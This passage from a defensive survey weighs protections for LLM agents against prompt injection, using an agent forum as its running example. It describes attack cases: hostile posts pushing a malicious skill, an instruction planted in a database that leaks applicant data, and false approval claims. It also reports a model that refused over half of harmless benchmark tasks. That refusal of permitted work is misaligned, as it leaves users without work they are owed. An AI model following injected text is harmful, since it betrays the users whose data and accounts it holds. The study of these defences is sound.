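- Malicious posts missed: 3,378 − 3,040 ≈ 340

Only 3,040 of the 8,220 flagged posts, or 37%, are malicious. The other 5,180 are counted as harmless, but losing some of them would matter little because they include posts that 10a Labs labelled toxic or manipulative. The assumed rates may also be too favourable. Paul and Nandy measured their rates on messages about company filings, and they warn that the classifier may not recognise new forms of injection.

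The next table repeats the calculation for other filters, using rates measured on AgentDojo for Prompt Guard 2 and on HTML pages for the two general-purpose models. It illustrates the trade-off but is not a forecast for Moltbook, since nobody has measured these filters on its posts.

| Filter | Harmless posts flagged | Malicious posts missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), set to 1% false positives | 2,250 | 1,030 | 51% |
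| Worked example | 5,180 | 340 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 9,080 | 670 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 32,260 | 120 | 9% |

A deployed browser agent's classifier also seems to have produced mostly false positives. To collect pages for *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with about 603,000 that the classifier had flagged and added others that matched pattern rules. Three frontier models then voted on every page, and only 58,036 passed as containing a real injection. Even if all of those came from the classifier, the models rejected about nine in ten of its flags. They may have missed some injections, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

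Moderators could review flagged posts before removing them. In the worked example, they would have about 480 posts a day to review, which would take eight hours at a minute each. They would have had more than ten times as many when Moltbook was receiving almost 149,000 posts a day. Without review, authors would lose harmless posts and might never find out why. Removing a post also affects everyone who would have read it, whereas a filter in one owner's gateway hides it only from her agent.

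False alarms would still affect her agent. If they fall independently on 2.3% of harmless posts, the chance of at least one among the 15 posts it loads by default on each visit is 1 − 0.977¹⁵, or about 30%. On those visits, a filter that checks each post separately would remove one or two posts, while a filter that treats the whole feed as a single tool result and drops it when anything looks suspicious would leave the agent with nothing to read.

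However, false alarms would cluster on posts that resemble attacks, including tutorials, skill descriptions and discussions of security, rather than occur independently. Agents that warned others about the weather skill or a manipulative post had to describe the attack, and Zhang and colleagues' pattern rules flagged what was essentially a bug report. A strict filter could therefore remove warnings along with attacks, yet miss a carefully reworded attack.

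An operator could exempt a section of the forum for security discussions from filtering, but attackers could post there too. Quoted attacks can also be harmful, because a susceptible agent may follow them. The operator could instead require authors to describe attacks without reproducing them. That would make the posts safer to read, but would give other agents less evidence for checking whether a warning was true.

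## Converting free text into fixed formats

Format conversion keeps only the facts a task requires, such as a price and a date, so unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise an attack. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a system of this kind for personal assistants that deal with companies' agents. It has two parts, which they call firewalls. One converts incoming messages into a fixed format, and the other makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant can share it.

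### From a sales pitch to a few fields

Each subject, such as travel, has its own format, which lists the permitted keys (field names) and a rule for each key's value. A room type must be one of a few listed options, a star rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and a stay must consist of two valid dates. The only free text is names, such as those of hotels and airlines, which nobody could list in full. There is no general field for a "message" or a "request".

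An incoming message goes through three steps.

1. A language model reads the message and fills in as many fields as it can. An ordinary program would struggle here, because people write dates and prices in so many ways.
2. An ordinary program checks the result against the format. It deletes any field that is not on the list and any value that breaks the rules.
3. The program replaces each name with a placeholder such as "hotel_1". It keeps a record of the real names and restores them in the assistant's replies.

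In an example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, a travel agent sends a chatty message about hotels in Berlin. The agent recommends one, then asks where the traveller works, saying that many employers have discounts.

| In the message | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| 15 to 18 March | Requested dates: 2025-03-15 to 2025-03-18 |
| The hotel's name | Property name: hotel_1 |
| Four stars | Star rating: 4 |
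| €145 a night with breakfast | Price per night: 145.0; currency: EUR; breakfast included: yes |
| A question about the travel budget | Budget confirmation needed: yes |
| Praise for the spa | Nothing |
| A promise of savings of 15–20% | Nothing |
| A request for the employer's name | Nothing |

The assistant can now compare the hotel with others without the sales talk. But the fixed format also leaves out the spa, a real feature that some travellers would pay for. And because the assistant sees only "hotel_1", it can't recognise a hotel that its user wants to avoid, unless other software compares the names.

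### Why the translation can be wrong

The translating model reads the stranger's original text, so an injection could take control of it. The argument that the assistant is still safe has three premises:

1. The assistant receives only what the checking program lets through.
2. The program lets through only words the designer chose, numbers, dates and its own placeholders.
3. An attacker cannot compose an instruction out of these.

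Even an attacker who controls the translating model cannot send the assistant an instruction, however cleverly they write. This relies on a short program and a well-designed format.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that allows only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The design also limits the length of any list of values, since a long enough sequence could encode text.

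A fixed format can still carry injected instructions if one of its fields holds free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) reports tests on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against an unprotected email agent. When the agent converted each email into a structured summary, 14.2% of the attacks still succeeded. The summary had a free-text field for the email body, and the same agent could also send messages. When a separate agent wrote the summaries, 63.7% of them still contained injected content, but none of the attacks succeeded.

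The checking program misses some translation errors, although Abdelnabi and colleagues say it catches any. If the model turns €145 into €154, the program accepts it. A dishonest hotel gains little from causing such an error, because it could lie about the price instead. The risk is greater on a forum. If a model translates a whole feed at once, an injection in one post could make it misreport the other posts. Translating each post separately would prevent this.

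### Making personal data less specific

Language models tend to share more than a task requires, even when nobody pressures them to. The second firewall therefore sits between the assistant and its user's files, where a language model applies a set of rules to whatever the assistant retrieves. This model receives neither the assistant's query nor the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent cannot persuade it to reveal more.

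When a family plans a holiday, the firewall converts their exact ages to "two adults, two children", their street address to "Paris area", and medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June to two days when the family is unavailable. It blocks passport numbers but lets through a strawberry allergy and the need for wheelchair access, because the travel agent needs to know about them. The assistant cannot leak the original details because it never receives them.

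This side has a weaker guarantee, since no program checks the model's work. Vague facts, such as a region, a rare allergy and a family's size, can also identify someone when combined, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not formally account for this. They also assume that the user's own files contain no injections, which is a large assumption for an OpenClaw agent with access to an inbox, since many emails come from strangers.

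### Results on ConVerse

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on the benchmark from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025). The benchmark contains 864 attacks, 611 on privacy and 253 on security, across travel, property and insurance. In each test, an assistant with access to an invented user's files and tools makes plans with an outside agent, which offers real options from a catalogue while pursuing a hidden aim.

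A privacy attack succeeds if the assistant reveals something private, or gives exact details where a general statement would do. For example, a home buyer's assistant may ask for a guest room for visiting family, but should not say whose parents visit, how often, or from where. In about 61% of the security attacks, the attacker tries to sell users something that goes against their wishes or budget. In the others, the attacker tries to get the assistant to cancel existing plans or send harmful emails. GPT-5 judges each result against a prepared answer.

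| Model | Privacy attacks, no firewalls | Privacy attacks, both firewalls | Security attacks, no firewalls | Security attacks, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 16.8% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 10.2% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (travel only) | 67.2% | 9.2% | 32.6% | 2.3% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse without protection. The firewalls brought very different models to similar levels, which suggests that protection depends more on the firewalls' design than on the model.

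Conversion provided most of the protection against security attacks. On the travel tasks, it cut GPT-5's attack success rate from 55.3% to 1.1% by itself, while the data firewall alone cut it to 30.8%. Both were needed to protect privacy. Conversion alone reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5% to 20.7%, partly because many intrusive questions had no matching field in the fixed format. The data firewall alone reduced it to 29.3%, and the two together reduced it to 7.8%. A simpler defence that either shares an item in full or blocks it did much worse. In a comparison on two travellers' data, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against it, compared with 5.5% against the firewalls.

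The firewalls mostly did not reduce the quality of the plans. Across all three domains, the assistants chose options that suited their users slightly better with the firewalls on. In the privacy tests, the share of required items in the plan rose from 82.8% to 92.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 96.6% to 91.5% for GPT-5. All of these conversations included an attack, so some of the improvement may come from removing that distraction. The results do not show that fixed formats help when both sides are honest.

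The attack rates call for caution because Gomaa and Abdelnabi helped create both the benchmark and the defence, and because the firewalls' privacy rules were learned partly from a sample of the benchmark's attacks. The rules worked almost as well for users whose data had not been used to write them. Among those users, 9.1% of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for the others, but all the attacks came from the same process.

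Nobody designed or tuned the attacks to get past the firewalls, either. The outside agent could change its approach over several turns, but it had instructions to drop an attempt after a few turns of resistance. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks defeated filters and a specially trained model. Injected instructions are unlikely to defeat the firewalls, because the fixed format doesn't let them through, but an attacker who concentrated on what the format does allow could probably do better than 3%.

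About three quarters of the remaining successful security attacks were sales of genuine products that the user did not need, mostly insurance, and each offer fitted the format. In most of the others, the assistant made the mistake without any influence from the outside agent. Most of the privacy failures were answers of the right kind that gave too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough.

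### A false price in a valid field

A message can fit the fixed format and still be false. For example, an offer of a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night would pass every check. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede this and add that conversion may make such lies harder to spot, because it removes pushy wording that might have made the assistant suspicious. They regard false prices as ordinary fraud, which booking platforms, reviews and the law already deal with. This is a fair answer for hotels, where a signed offer would also give the traveller evidence, but it is less convincing for a forum where accounts are free and anonymous. The system could also compare prices with a trusted source, but many claims on a forum have no such source.

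Combining many reports helps if most of them are honest. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The agent then takes the median of each score across all reviews, so a single dishonest review has little effect. Someone with enough fake accounts could still control the medians.

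Claims of permission are harder still to handle. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A format could reduce this to "approved: yes", but the field would look the same whether or not the claim was true. Leaving the field out would block real approvals too, so the assistant would need a signed approval.

### A question with no field

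When a message contains something the designer did not anticipate, the checking program deletes it, and the assistant may never learn that anything is missing. Abdelnabi and colleagues report a success that shows why this matters. A travel agent said that the climbing and diving companies needed to know the traveller's prescriptions. Without the firewalls, GPT-5 listed them all, including an antidepressant. In the other run, the firewalls deleted the request. The assistant told the agent that the traveller had no medical needs that would affect the activities, and asked it to finalise the dive.

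The judge counted this as a success because nothing private had leaked. But the assistant had no basis for its statement, and a real diving company has good reason to ask about medication. In another case, the reply to a request for an equipment delivery address was "the London area", which protects the user's privacy but would be useless to a courier. ConVerse treats both requests as attacks, so it does not measure what happens when such requests are genuine.

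A better design would at least tell the assistant that the program had removed something, and let it ask its user. It could also let the assistant choose its own questions. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides strangers' text on a web page from the agent. The agent can ask a second model any question about a hidden passage, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a list. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the second model, which sees only that passage.

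When free text is converted into a fixed format, an agent could ask how often a houseplant needs watering and get only the answer "7". This method was tested on ten purpose-built websites, including a forum, and on GitLab, a software-development site. On the ten purpose-built sites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded.

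Some GitLab tasks, such as finding out what new feature a user had requested, could not be done with fixed formats because the answer had to be free text. For these, Nikolić and colleagues had the user approve the text before the agent could read it. This works for an occasional passage, but an agent that checks a forum every 30 minutes would overwhelm its owner with requests. The agent also has to choose its questions in advance, so it would miss useful information that those questions don't cover.

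### A philosophical discussion

Many of Moltbook's posts are about subjects such as consciousness and identity. A fixed format could record a post's topic, the position it takes and the number of replies. But a careful argument and a careless one for the same position would look identical, and an agent could not reply to either. Placeholders would not help, because an agent that received "argument_1" could count it or pass it on but not disagree with it.

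Abdelnabi and colleagues say that restricting language is "not possible" in general-purpose applications such as a search engine, because the model has to read text there. They expect their guarantees to be strongest in fields like travel, where designers can list most of the vocabulary, and weaker in programming or open-ended collaboration.

Jacob and colleagues measured the loss for three kinds of work. Their defence reduced attack success to zero in each.

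| Task | Completed without defence | Completed with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Shopping and scheduling tasks lost no performance because they depend mainly on scores and times. An agent fixing a bug, however, normally reads a report explaining what went wrong. In the protected version, one model read the report and passed on only the type of bug, the files and the line numbers. Without the explanation, the fixing agent's success rate dropped by about a third.

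The podcast post on Moltbook is more like a bug report than a hotel offer, because its value is in the explanation. An open forum could therefore use fixed formats for prices, dates and other routine facts, but not for the posts that agents learn most from. An agent's owner has to either keep it from reading those posts or let it read them and limit what it can do.

### Who would write the formats

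The firewall converts a message after it arrives, so senders can write in ordinary language, and an owner could adopt a format for her own agent immediately, without their agreement. But senders would not know which facts each recipient's format kept. A hotel might disclose building work next door and never find out that most assistants had discarded the warning.

A shared format would solve this, but somebody would have to decide what goes into it. On a forum, the operator could decide, which would give it control over what agents can tell each other. Industry bodies can set formats for narrow subjects such as banking, but Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to standardise every task a language model can perform. Their alternative, Agora, lets agents agree on formats among themselves.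 Two agents negotiate in ordinary language, write the result down as a "protocol document" and use it for later exchanges. Other agents can also adopt the document, which needs no approval from a central authority. For rare requests, agents go back to ordinary language.

Marro and colleagues designed Agora mainly to make communication cheaper and more flexible, and it would not provide the firewalls' guarantee. Unfamiliar agents still exchange free text while they negotiate and whenever they fall back on ordinary language. A protocol document also consists of plain-text instructions to an agent, so it could carry an injection. Negotiation also adds delay and uses many tokens, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026).

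Learning formats from past conversations is much easier than writing them by hand. Jacob and colleagues, who designed their formats by hand, needed considerable testing to find one that worked for bug fixing. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 generate formats from simulated conversations for two users in each domain, and the results had 112 to 217 keys. The method also needs few examples. With half or a quarter of the data, at most one of 12 privacy attacks and one of 12 security attacks succeeded in a small test.

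Learned formats would be less reliable on an open forum. Abdelnabi and colleagues learned their formats only from harmless conversations, because hostile ones might have added fields that no legitimate task needs, such as a full medical history. Anyone who wanted to learn a format from Moltbook would first have to separate harmless posts from hostile ones, as a filter must. They would at least do this in advance, with time for people to review the result. But a format learned from old posts covers only what agents have already discussed.

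## Letting agents read freely while limiting what they may do

An owner can leave posts as strangers wrote them and restrict her agent's actions instead. This defence does not depend on recognising an attack, so it should work as well against new wording as against old. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues state that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their designs prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

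### Separate permissions for each role

The simplest restriction is to give each agent only the tools its job requires. One agent might read Moltbook and write reports, while another has the calendar login but never sees the forum. The first agent then can't follow the houseplant post's suggestion because it has no calendar tool.

If software outside the model checks every call, role permissions guarantee that a hijacked agent cannot use a tool outside its role, but they do not prevent it from misusing the tools its role allows. In the tests by Paul and Nandy, role limits stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool but did much less against attacks through tool output. Moltbook lacks such outside checks. Palo Alto Networks' *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security* (2026) points out that agents there set their own limits, which therefore do not restrict them.

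Permissions can also be narrower than those of a role. Progent, for example, checks each tool call and its arguments against rules for the current task. Li, Wen and colleagues tested it in *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of long tasks with about 33 tools each. With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

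The right permissions also depend on how the agent does the job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a report that an agent could prepare on its own computer or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. The second plan needs every permission it asks for, but the task does not. They recommend looking first for a plan *π* that satisfies

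*A(π) ⊆ G*

where *A(π)* is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is the set the owner has already granted.

Restrictions can also disappear when one program passes a permission to another. Suppose an owner allows her agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a general credential for sending mail. The mail server will then accept a message to Bob even if it checks the credential correctly.

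### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Attack through the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything from outside | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
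| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make the answer about that document wrong |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the text that passes through the program |
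| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

An action selector is very safe but cannot use the content it fetches, so it would be useless on a forum. The dual-model and code patterns let an agent work with strangers' text, and most recent research builds on them.

### Fixing the plan before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these two patterns in CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it on newer models. Suppose the houseplant owner asks for a summary of the forum's watering advice by email.

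1. A privileged model sees only her request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program that fetches the posts, has them summarised and emails her the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the posts in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the posts and writes the summary. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
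4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the contents came from and whether the owner's policies allow the call.

The program might be as short as this:

```
posts = read_forum("houseplants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the watering advice", posts)
send_email(to=owner, body=summary)
```

The hostile post can distort the summary, but it cannot create a calendar entry because the program contains no calendar call. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, a stranger's text may determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one. Policies can add protection, for example by forbidding the agent to email private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

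The guarantee assumes that the owner's request contains no injection, that the tool descriptions are accurate and that the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current interpreter misses some dependencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that it can still treat a value as trusted when an untrusted condition determined that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a language built for security, because Python programs are hard to analyse in advance.

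### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator then included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker.

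Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that includes tool output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases for each model. For four of the five models, the table shows results with CaMeL running separately in each agent and with multi-CaMeL.

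| Model | Tasks completed: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Attack success: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% |

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and these refusals make its loss look larger than it is. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

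For GPT-5.5, the test showed a drawback to CaMeL and no benefit, since none of the attacks worked on the unprotected model. But the attacks were fixed, and CaMeL's protection should matter more against adaptive attacks like those that defeated GPT-5.5 in *BrowseSafe++*. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. CaMeL protected best overall, but it also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models.

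Multi-CaMeL works when one agent directs the others, because the orders then come from a known source. On Moltbook, no agent is in charge of another. An agent could safely treat every post it reads as data, but then the podcast post's directions could not become part of a plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave networks of equals as an open problem.

### Labelling data by source

Information-flow control is a more flexible approach. It lets the agent change its plan during a task, but tracks what has influenced it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe a system called FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is

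*label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)*

The join operation, written ⊔, combines the restrictions. Data computed from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read *x*, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read *y*, only Ben and Cara may read *z*, which is computed from both.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a sensitive action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

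An agent that only followed these rules would soon be unable to take sensitive actions, because reading a single post would make its whole context window untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planning model open a variable if it needs to. Opening one makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks sensitive actions. The planning model can also use format conversion, in which a quarantined model answers a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence a sensitive action.

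Such an answer can still do harm if the sender has no right to give it, as with the emailed claim that a head of department had approved a refund. Zhou and Zhang therefore separate evidence from authority. An agent can take Alice's address from a directory, but a retrieved document cannot add Bob to the list of recipients.

If its labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees that untrusted data cannot drive the actions a policy protects, and that confidential data does not flow directly to outsiders. It does not prevent indirect leaks, since someone who sees which tools the agent calls may infer what it read. It also assumes that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

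Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. They did not count attacks that only changed the agent's text, so the result does not show that the agent's summaries were accurate.

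| Tasks completed without an attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also handled the variables clumsily. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

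### A hostile post and an agent with little to lose

Suppose the houseplant owner takes away her forum agent's access to her calendar, inbox, files and money. It can still read Moltbook, keep notes, post comments and write her a daily summary. It then reads a hostile post that claims a plant-care skill is safe and popular and asks agents to recommend it. The agent has nothing private to leak and cannot pay anyone, but the post can still do damage.

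The owner may be the first victim. If the summary reports that the forum recommends the skill, she may install it on her main assistant, which has all the permissions she took away from this one. Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would necessarily prevent this, because the agent is only returning the summary she asked for. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could require the content of a message to be trusted too, but an agent under that policy could never send her a summary of strangers' posts. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim to its source, which would at least let her see that the recommendation came from one new account.

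The agent may also repeat the recommendation in a comment. Other agents, some with access to inboxes and payment tools, then read it from an account with a good record. Her restrictions protect only her, and she may never hear about the harm. She could remove the commenting tool, but her agent would then take from the forum without contributing. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that text should not become more trusted by passing from one agent to another. Readers on an open forum can apply this principle only by distrusting every post, because a hostile agent can leave out where its text came from.

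The slowest route is through memory. The agent might save a note that the skill is safe, and a month later the owner might give it a shopping tool or let her main assistant read its notes. By then the claim looks like her own agent's conclusion. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disposable agent that deals with strangers, receives only the data it needs and disappears when the task ends. A separate, permanent agent keeps the owner's profile. This stops an injection from surviving inside the disposable agent, but that agent still sends a report to the permanent one, and the filter that checks the report may miss a false claim.

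Labels that last from one session to the next would help more. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line shell for agents that keeps such labels on files. The note about the skill would still be labelled untrusted a month later, and a policy could stop the agent from buying anything based on it.

### When the plan has to change

A defence that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads strangers' posts would block the main benefit of collaborating, which is hearing things its owner did not think of. The family doctor's agent could have planned to read the forum, but another agent that wants to copy its podcast skill cannot plan the steps before reading the post.

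Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection with AgentDyn. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. DRIFT, one of the defences they tested, makes a plan at the start but has a second model judge proposed changes to that plan.

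| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security means little here, since it completed none of the tasks. Newer models would not fix this, because a plan that cannot change will fail any task that requires changing it. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets outside content determine what the agent does, so the tasks that most need a flexible agent are also the most dangerous.

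A planner can try to anticipate more possibilities by adding branches to its plan. For agents that operate a desktop computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports plans with an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. This can work for software whose screens are fairly predictable, but no plan can include a branch for every idea a stranger might have.

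The reply to the objection is that many tasks need only reading, and a person can approve the rest. AgentDojo offers some support. Li and colleagues found that only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20 in a broader category, tasks where the planner must see outside data to decide what to do or say. On either count, an agent could plan most of the tasks in advance. But they are mainly office chores, and a forum would probably bring more surprises. Even so, tutorials and guides are a minority of Moltbook's posts, and an agent could read and summarise most of the others without taking any other action.

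In AgentDyn, agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without it. CaMeL's score of zero therefore shows how it performs when its fixed plan fails and no user can approve a new one.

Zhou and Zhang describe how approval could work in stages. The owner first allows limited exploration. The agent then looks for a plan within its existing permissions and, if there is none, asks for the specific extra access it needs. An agent that had read the podcast post could tell its owner that copying the idea would need access to one newsletter and a text-to-speech service. She could grant those two permissions without letting the post's author decide anything.

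### The cost of asking

Requiring approval protects an owner only if she reads the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Zhang, Su and colleagues add that people tend to switch off controls that are too much trouble. An agent that visits Moltbook every 30 minutes makes 48 visits a day. If each visit led to one request, the owner would soon stop reading them. If only one visit in ten led to a request, she would get about five a day, which is manageable.

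Information-flow control can reduce the number of human approvals needed, because software can approve any action that the labels show to be safe. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals an agent would need in the tasks it completed. On AgentDojo, basic labelling cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. Their agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, cut it by a factor of up to 1.9. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. Even a 1.9-fold reduction would leave 25 of the 48 daily requests in the worst case above.

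These figures measure how often an agent would interrupt its owner, but not how often the owner would catch an attack. Kolluri and colleagues measured them in the absence of attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful task.

Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten chores, she confirms once that the email is genuine, and the agent does all ten. This saves nine requests, but if she overlooks an injection in the email, the agent will treat that as trusted too. Endorsement makes sense for a short email from a colleague. It makes less sense for a feed of 15 posts by strangers, because she would have to read the whole feed carefully after delegating that work to the agent.

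Even a careful approval can permit more than the owner intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. The same can happen when a purchase times out and the agent tries again, unaware that the first attempt went through. Software can prevent the double purchase by reserving the single permitted item before either helper acts, and by giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier. If the owner withdraws her approval, she can stop the agent's next message, but she can't recall one that a stranger has already received.

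## The argument that security and openness must trade off

Each defence described so far makes the system less useful to honest users. Filters remove useful posts, fixed formats discard explanations, and fixed plans prevent agents from using what they learn. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable because a fully autonomous agent will always either comply with some attacks or refuse some legitimate requests. They base this on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity and on a short theorem.

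### Judging an action by its context

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, the theory that whether information may pass from one party to another depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor, who may not normally pass them to her employer. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as consent or a legal duty. A flow that breaks an established norm is presumed wrong, but a new practice can justify changing the norm if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting.

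Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from information to actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The table shows how this applies to their example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it.

| Parameter | What the agent has to establish | In the refund request |
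|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who really made the request | An employee, or someone posing as one |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The company, which would pay |
| Type | What the request would make the agent do | Send money |
| Terms | Who authorised it | The head of department, according to the email |

Even an agent that gets all five right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. An attacker can therefore lie about a parameter or about the reasons for acting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false.

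They also apply the five parameters to attacks from the ConVerse benchmark. In one, an outside agent gave a false sender by passing on a demand from an insurance partner that might not exist. In another, it gave a false type by describing a non-refundable deposit as a hold. A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe these claims.

### The theorem

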